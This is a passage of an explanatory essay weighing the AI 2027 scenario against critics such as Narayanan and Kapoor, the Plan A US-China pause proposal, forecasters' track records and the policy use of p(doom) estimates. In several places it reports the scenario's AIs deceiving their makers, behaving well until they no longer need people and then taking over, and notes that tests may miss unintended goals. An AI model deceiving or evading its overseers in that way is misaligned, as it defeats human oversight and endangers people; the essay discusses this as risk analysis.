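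Yudkowsky raised a simpler objection under the same post. Chatbots had drawn some users into delusions, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of them. He added that governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19. Buterin's defences may all be possible, but somebody has to pay for them and install them before they are needed.

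Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, and that people would have more time to build defences if AI arrived later. Buterin's criticism makes the quick, clean extinction in AI 2027 less believable. It casts much less doubt on a scenario in which one disloyal AI has already won the trust of its company and government, because the people who could order defences would see no need for them.

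### Institutions that move slowly

Buterin's defences depend on people adopting new technology quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect adoption to be slow. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. It appeared two weeks after AI 2027. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect it to change the world over decades.

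"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of an AI method from the making of useful products, people's decisions to use them, and the changes in firms and laws needed to benefit fully from them. An AI called AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practice, but they took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electric power hardly raised productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners rebuilt their factories around production lines.

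Hospitals, for example, have reason to remain cautious about predictive tools. The company Epic built one to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to warn the doctor.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against the paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, it would soon be sent back for repair, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. This is a good argument against scenarios in which a machine is obviously too literal, but it doesn't work against AI 2027, where the AIs behave well until they no longer need people. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's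 internals and use other AIs to check it.

They also think that governments know how to stop companies from neglecting safety to compete. Regulators did it in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Social media is their counterexample, because it is hard to prove which harms a feed has caused, and regulators were slow to act. They exclude military AI from the analysis, which is a large omission when judging AI 2027, where two governments race because each fears the other's weapons.

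Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle in AI 2027 than in most of the economy, because the decisive changes happen inside one company, which can start using its own AI the day it finishes training it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't become powerful in a laboratory alone, because it has to learn from the world outside. If they are wrong, slow institutions become a danger, because a hospital or ministry that takes twenty years to adopt a useful tool may take as long to adopt a defence. They acknowledge that regulation already lags behind technology and recommend resilience, which means preparing in ways that limit the damage from shocks nobody predicted. Better cyber defences, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help whether or not superintelligence is coming.

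When the AI 2027 team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look much like 2025. They declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explained that such forecasts make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence, and that political choices could lead to radically different futures. That may well be true, but without dates to compare, readers can't judge whether institutions would react in time. They did say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

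### What both camps signed

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by three AI 2027 authors with Narayanan, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. At the two-day workshop that led to the article, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI 2027 forecasters that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI, which they define as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Both groups also agreed that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within ten years, the results will not be normal at all. The AI 2027 forecasters thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many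 jobs for at least fifty years.

Both camps expect existing institutions to absorb weaker AI fairly gradually, and neither expects ordinary adaptation to be enough for strong AGI that arrives soon. This agreement greatly narrows the dispute about institutions, so a critic who cites electricity or the internet against AI 2027 is mostly disputing its assumptions about AI capabilities.

They also agreed that companies should report on their safety measures and let independent auditors check them, that governments should hire more experts, and that nobody should give current AIs control of critical systems. They thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous because outsiders can't respond to something they don't know about. And they wrote that AIs will continue to have goals their makers didn't intend, and that tests will often miss them. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier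 argument that a badly behaved system would fail its early trials, though both still expect other controls to contain such a system.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, has a method for making writers think about reactions. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the author should ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everybody has already done whatever serves them best, given what everybody else is doing. If somebody in the story has an obvious move and doesn't make it, the author has to explain why.

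Many people say America should beat China to AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen asks what America would do with its lead in the year before China caught up. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, but people who want to win the race rarely say which. Laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause may prevent some reckless products, but they don't help a company that has to choose between trusting a suspicious AI and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind.

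The method changed the group's own plans. While writing a story in which America and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder, its members noticed that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop it, and made this a priority in their actual recommendations.

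Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each country, and that cheating is worth 20 if undetected and nothing if detected. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, cheating is worth 20(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below one half. If undetected cheating were worth 40, inspectors would have to catch at least three cheats in four to remove the incentive to cheat.

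The AI Futures Project admits that writing detailed scenarios has drawbacks. Readers may argue about trivial details because they can't tell which parts of a story its author is sure of and which are guesses. A busy official can read a list of principles faster than a story. Writing in detail can make authors more confident while they are still confused about whatever they skipped, and they may become too attached to one future. To counter this attachment, the group suggests writing many scenarios and choosing policies that work in most of them, which is close to the scenario planning that governments already do.

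Another weakness, which a reader pointed out under the post, is that leaders don't always follow their country's interests. If the Chinese president insulted the American president on television, American policy might change completely even though both countries' incentives stayed the same. The group allows for irrational behaviour as long as the author explains it, but an author can blame almost any convenient decision on somebody's temper.

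### Plan A

The story about the pause became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, America and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country places data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. *Plan A* calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare. The deal is thus meant to let institutions react at their usual speed.

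Plan A recommends the deal and predicts what would follow if governments made it, but its authors don't expect them to. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the authors' individual estimates of the chance of Plan A range from 3% to 15%, and that they see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. If the first range covers only the making of the deal, the chance that governments make it and keep it largely intact for a decade is about 2% to 8%. According to Timewell, a site for business readers, the authors think an unrestrained race is the most likely path, at 25% to 50%.

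Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped improve the plan, criticized it for selective optimism. Ngo said a reader can't easily tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied that a supplement separates them. Other supplements cover the plan's assumptions, how the deal might decay, how inspectors would verify it, and its economic effects.

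The economic predictions are extreme for a plan to slow AI down. A footnote that a reader quoted under the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI and robots. That means doubling about every 16 months. Binder's fastest estimates, four years for the first doubling and one for each doubling after that, would give 128-fold growth in a decade without any limits. Reaching 200-fold would therefore require either a build-up that starts before 2030 or better technology than Binder assumed. In the plan, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Losing nearly all jobs within a few years would strain any government, and the US government would also have to keep an unprecedented treaty. Mowshowitz thought the economic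 predictions were too optimistic but that the plan could survive without them.

### Would they sign it?

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't make a deal acceptable to both sides. Plan A offers China access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would find hardest to accept. But a deal that protected America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection wouldn't solve this. In the example above, it raises *p*, but the deal is still worth 10, so a government that values the race at 12 will still refuse to sign.

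China might sign if it feared the race enough. If its leaders believed that racing carried a 25% chance of a catastrophe that left them with nothing, the race would be worth only 9 to them. The authors rely on a similar shift. According to Friedman, they think the Chinese Communist Party will change its mind once it appreciates what superintelligence would mean. Friedman answers that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

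He also thinks the plan is wrong about how the American government works. A president can't force private laboratories and data centres into a ten-year international regime alone, because Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' objections and the Senate has to consent to a treaty. The plan calls for inspectors to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, using equipment that in many cases doesn't exist yet. It also calls for Canada and Mongolia to host the vulnerable data centres. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing thousands of Chinese data centres into their country when the reason for putting them there is that the United States could easily attack them.

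A reader of the announcement noticed that nobody in the story proposes a government takeover of the AI companies, even though AI dominates the 2028 election and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. The government has legal powers it could try to use, and many voters dislike the companies. Asking the question about equilibrium should reveal gaps like this one, but the inventors of the method missed it.

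The plan is unlikely to happen, but its possible failure matters more. The paper itself gives a 48% chance of serious trouble within ten years, so the plan has to be judged partly on how it could fail. Davidson worries that computer chips would pile up while the deal held. If it then collapsed, companies could use all of them at once, and AI might advance faster than if there had never been a deal. The plan's safeguard is that countries threaten to destroy each other's data centres, but Friedman fears this would tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.

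Many of these critics found the technical parts of Plan A more believable than the politics. Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw. These steps are easier to believe because each requires less of the people involved, but he hasn't shown that they would be enough if superintelligence were a few years away. Mowshowitz quotes several people who think Plan A is the best plan anyone has written down. Nate Soares called it the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. He hoped that trying it might persuade world leaders to shut down the development of superintelligence altogether. Plan A asks to be compared with rival plans, and few of them are nearly as detailed.

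### How governments reacted in 2026

Some of the reactions in these scenarios have begun to appear in the real world. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Four days later, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

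This is more than one would expect from Friedman's argument, and it somewhat supports the idea that Beijing's view can change. But *Qiushi* didn't call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own opinion. China's official record of the meeting added little about the guardrails. In terms of the example, the leaders may have begun to think the race is worth less than they thought, but they haven't said who would inspect what.

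American politicians have also paid attention to the scenarios. Vice President Vance read AI 2027. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, less than three months after Plan A came out. That is quick for Congress, but a hearing doesn't require the government to act. Mowshowitz thought the government's response to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, would have sounded like fantasy a few months earlier, but he still judged that the country was mostly on the path of an unrestrained race.

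Governments have so far been faster to talk about superintelligence than a reader of AI 2027 might have guessed, but much slower to limit it than Plan A requires. Plan A allows until 2029 to get from guardrails to inspectors. Chinese laboratories openly discuss self-improving AI, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to have started believing in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they have little reason to ask their government for a pause.

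## How have such scenarios fared against events?

AI 2027 is less than two years old, so events have tested only its opening. Older predictions about technology have had decades to come true or fail, so they give a rough idea of how often thoughtful guesses about the distant future are right.

Tyler Cowen once asked how good past thinkers had been at this, and he didn't want to hear only about those who are famous for getting something right. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took up the challenge. Karnofsky was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. At his request, Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb ignored their stories and used only their nonfiction.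 These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving out the ambiguous | Hit rate, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. He also expected traffic to float a foot or two above the ground.

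Karnofsky thought this record was fine. The programmer Dan Luu scored futurists from a Wikipedia list and concluded that they had done badly. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3%. John Naisbitt studied trends in newspapers, and Luu found his predictions too vague to score.

### What counts as a hit

Karnofsky and Luu looked at different people, but scoring rules also matter a great deal. Arb's strictest category contained only difficult technology predictions with a definite date. Asimov got five right and one wrong, or 83%. Four more were ambiguous, and counting them as wrong would lower his score to 50%.

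A hit rate also means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were, because anyone can score well by predicting that impossible things won't happen. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, but 18 of the other 43. Some of his successes were safe claims, such as that nobody would travel through time.

A hit rate also leaves out how confident the forecaster was. According to a 2002 paper, about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* were accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought they had been 90–95% sure of each one, and so called them grossly overconfident. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, penalizes overconfidence. It is the average of *(p − x)²*, where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to a hundred claims,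 of which 45 come true, scores 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Someone who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25 without knowing anything. Karnofsky replied that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He's right, but readers who take such forecasters' confidence at face value will still be misled.

Predictions also seem to be less accurate for more distant years. About half of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

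The record of these writers suggests that bold claims about technology several decades away come true perhaps a third to half of the time, if scored generously. That rate is too high to dismiss such claims as fantasy. But a scenario combines dozens of claims, so the whole scenario is less likely to come true than a single claim.

### AI in surveys and in novels

Forecasters of human-level AI have no comparable record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review of their methods, found that hardly any forecasts had reached their target dates, so nobody can tell whose probabilities to trust. The forecasts are also unstable. In 2023 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median for the full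 automation of labour was 2116. Automation takes longer because companies also have to adopt the machines, but a gap of 69 years suggests that many of the researchers had not thought hard about either date.

The RAND review also credits science fiction with foreseeing discontinuous change. It is easier to foresee that something will change abruptly than to foresee what will change. *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, a ranking by the writer James Yu (2026), illustrates this. Yu listed the main features of how people built, used and sold AI over the past decade, then scored famous stories on each. Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first with 65 out of 100, largely because its characters spend years teaching their software creatures and then struggle to pay to keep them running. Heinlein, who had the worst record for nonfiction, came fourth with a novel in which a computer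 learns what is funny from people's ratings of its jokes.

None of the top five stories got any points for AI that makes discoveries, the most striking thing AI did in 2026. Yu found no story from before 2017 that clearly described the path from popular chatbots to agents that find new mathematics. The scores are one reader's judgment, and the categories were chosen after the events, which should have made it easier for some story to fit.

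### A story written in 2021

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time, as he later did with AI 2027. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Clara Collier (2026) went through the earlier scenario with him and found it "frighteningly accurate".

Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 companies would spend over $100 million on training a model and earn enough to cover it. He also predicted that America would restrict China's access to chips in 2024, but it did so in 2022. For 2025, he wrote that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering, in organised groups he called "bureaucracies", which people now call agent frameworks. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026, with hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots,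 though the actual number is over a billion.

He was also wrong about a lot. He expected AI propaganda to become so effective that American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology, each with built-in censorship. He thought new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but most were late and the shortage got worse. He expected language models to become agents by learning to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. Scott Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed exceptions.

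Luck is a weaker explanation for Kokotajlo's success than it would be for a stock-picker's, because very few people wrote detailed five-year stories about AI in 2021. If a hundred writers with no special insight had tried, each with a 2% chance of doing this well, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, and that writer would be the one interviewed. A bigger problem than luck is that Kokotajlo attached few numbers to his story, so he and a sympathetic interviewer had to decide what counted as a hit.

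Kokotajlo's 2021 story was most accurate about what developers would do next with language models, and least accurate about politics, propaganda and chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had not predicted robots everywhere and had said that AI would not yet raise GDP growth. That is a fair defence of the 2021 story but a weaker one of AI 2027, whose second half depends on politics and factories.

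### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains more numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events by calculating a pace of progress, where 100% means that events are keeping up with the story. In February 2026 they estimated the pace at about 65%. With more data, they raised the estimate to 75% in July and then to a range of 70–90% in August.

Individual results varied widely around the average. AI 2027 predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's model, but at only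 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised.

Other forecasters made similar errors about 2025. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, the median forecast for the same coding test was 88% by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. The same forecasters predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who had registered predictions in December 2024, was also too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. These errors are surprising because people often suspect AI companies of doing well on tests and badly in the market.

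The least accurate prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, which matters most to the rest of the scenario. In February, this speed-up was advancing at only 17% of the predicted pace, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The scenario's starting estimate had therefore been too high, but the rate of increase from there was closer to what they had expected.

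In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between the start and the end of 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 to account for the slower pace gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to about mid-2029. This estimate depends on the assumption that everything slows by the same proportion.

The story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, but its account of the middle of the year did not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that China's government had not pooled the country's AI projects as it does in the story, and that the leading American companies were less secure than the story's OpenBrain. It calls the prediction about public attention to AI the biggest error, but says the survey chosen to measure that attention was probably a poor one.

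Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which is a reason for caution. But they published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, and they preferred a way of calculating the average that made them look worse. It gave about 65% in February, whereas averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%.

### Revisions in both directions

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. This table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software:

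| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the AI Futures Project said that coding agents had improved faster than it expected. New models had continued a fast trend, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one. In August the group added that its dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down, and this assumption may have made the dates slightly earlier.

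The largest revision came on 10 November. METR, the group that measures how long a task AI can complete, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80% of this acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in AI 2027. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

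Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. This could mean that AI is moving extraordinarily fast, that the model was poor, or that METR's estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the true figure were 1.3, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up, and the model would have been much less wrong.

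Lifland and colleagues checked their new date with several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The dates are similar partly because many of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Forecasters that uncertain should expect to change their forecasts a lot when good evidence arrives, and doing so is not a fault in itself. But the size of the changes shows that nobody should have relied much on a particular year.

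### The sceptics' record

Sceptics seldom give dates, but Taylor Lunt did in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), putting the predictions on record to be able to claim credit later. Lunt expected that by the end of 2027, AI would not be meaningfully improving itself, robots would not be useful outside demonstrations, and people would still use "superintelligence" for something in the future. Lunt also expected people to broadly agree that language models had stopped improving much, and AI to produce no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident.

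The last of these has already failed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lunt's reasoning has failed too. Lunt had argued that language models are good at recall and routine steps but that their design makes them terrible at "deep thinking", the kind that finds new connections. Lunt discounted olympiad problems because models had seen millions like them, but that objection doesn't apply here because nobody had seen a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before.

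Lunt's prediction about self-improvement also looks weak if METR is even roughly right. Several of Lunt's other predictions still look safe, but we would learn little if they came true, because Lifland agreed that most of Lunt's list described the middle case. He considered AI 2027 faster than about 80% of the futures he thought possible.

Those who expected very fast progress made mistakes too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for a leap in 2025 that would let AI complete eight-hour coding tasks half of the time by August, but it didn't happen. The length of task that AI could handle was doubling every 135 days, compared with a historical average of about 210, so progress was roughly 50% faster than usual. A sceptic who looked only at 2025 could reasonably have felt vindicated.

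The best-known careful sceptics took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters had outstanding records on short-term questions, mostly about world affairs. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the median among AI experts was 3%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

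Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how fast AI improves, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on extinction. The institute later found little relationship between participants' estimates of long-term risk and their accuracy on questions whose answers were by then known.

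### How much of the premise is now real

In late 2026, researchers can measure part of the capability premise directly.

Mathematics is the strongest case. Bostrom once imagined a machine that seizes the universe's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved the hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance and 17 million lines of code. In the same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This problem about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the 1970s.

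Results are more mixed in AI research, the ability that an intelligence explosion needs. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% doesn't describe research as a whole. If they now hand over harder tasks than they did in March, the rise also understates the improvement. Sarma and colleagues suggested that planners should rethink any assumption of slow progress once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure doesn't measure that share, but comparing the two is no longer absurd.

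For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82% of that standard. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out which findings mattered. Models do worse at this kind of work than at proofs, probably in large part because a computer can check a proof, while only a person with good judgement can tell whether a research report has missed the point.

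AI now outperforms nearly everyone at some of the hardest intellectual work but does some ordinary work worse than a competent employee. It is far beyond what many critics called science fiction ten years ago, though it is not yet superintelligence.

People who know these results well still disagree about what comes next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

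Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since full automation includes physical work and Patel's prediction for 2030 concerns expertise. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about whether success in mathematics will spread to work that is harder to check. Even Erdil, the sceptic here, gives a one-in-five chance within about two years, and people don't usually call something that likely science fiction.

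### What early success can't test

Collier told Kokotajlo that some later events in AI 2027 seemed implausible to her, and asked how much the success of his 2021 story should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. He said the 2021 story covered a few steps, from programs that predict text to agents, whereas AI 2027 covers many more, including new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion.

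Evidence supports one story over another only if it was more likely under the first. Suppose one person expects AIs to take over in 2030 and another expects equally capable AIs to stay under control. Both expect AI to automate coding first, so seeing that happen wouldn't favour either prediction. Seeing an AI cooperate in 2026 wouldn't either, because both people would expect it. Even the AIs in AI 2027 cooperate until they no longer need people.

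The events of 2026 make the premise that superintelligence will exist more likely. If someone raises their estimate of that chance from 50% to 90%, but keeps their earlier guess that superintelligence would have a 10% chance of causing disaster, their estimate of the chance of disaster by that route rises from 5% to 9%.

Some evidence distinguishes between the main views. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their picture of AI as a normal technology was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself, so METR's estimate counts against their view to the extent that it is accurate. But the claims about growth and collapse are still almost untested. Binder's doubling time can't be checked because no country has an automated economy, and Citrini Research's crash is not due until late 2027.

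Even the intelligence explosion in AI 2027 rests mainly on numbers for stages of AI development that haven't happened yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that people would need 19 years without AI's help to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. But they expected AI to make the work 25 times faster at first, and the step to take only a few months. Lunt traced the 19-year figure through the research supplements, asking why it wasn't one month or a thousand years, and found only the forecasters' judgement behind it. The speed-up that so surprised the forecasters in November was 1.7 times, compared with the 25 they forecast for this later stage.

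## How much weight should a decision give to an unproven scenario?

Governments have to set budgets and pass laws on AI before anyone can replace the guesses behind AI 2027 with measurements. Some critics think such guesses should have very little influence on policy. Others answer that when the worst outcome is extinction, even a shaky guess deserves a lot of weight. Government planners often compare several scenarios instead, without estimating how likely each one is.

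### Numbers without a method

In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued for giving little weight to guesses about the probability of existential risk from AI, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they wrote, people would ask for evidence. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

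Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents. Their estimates may vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count, which is good enough for setting prices. But there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and we can't infer from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Scientists can also use theory to estimate a risk. For a catastrophic asteroid impact, they extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

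That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

They also doubt that a good track record shows which forecasters to trust. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

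Those numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. We could therefore use a very large tournament to learn who exaggerates rare risks in general. We still couldn't use it to learn who is right about AI, because skill at judging the risk of floods may not carry over to judging the risk from AI.

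The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. That is unfair, since both writers accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using p(doom) estimates to limit people's freedom, because a government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept.

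A reader, Aryeh Englander, made a better objection on AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He's right that this uncertainty weakens arguments both for and against restrictions. If nobody can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 10%, governments shouldn't act as though it were either 10% or zero.

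A single probability doesn't show how much is known and how much is uncertain. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

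In the same way, an expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence that it won't happen (a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 25%) or might know almost nothing (a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%). Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. This would show them how much they don't know, but they would still have to decide what to do about it.

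### Who benefits from the story

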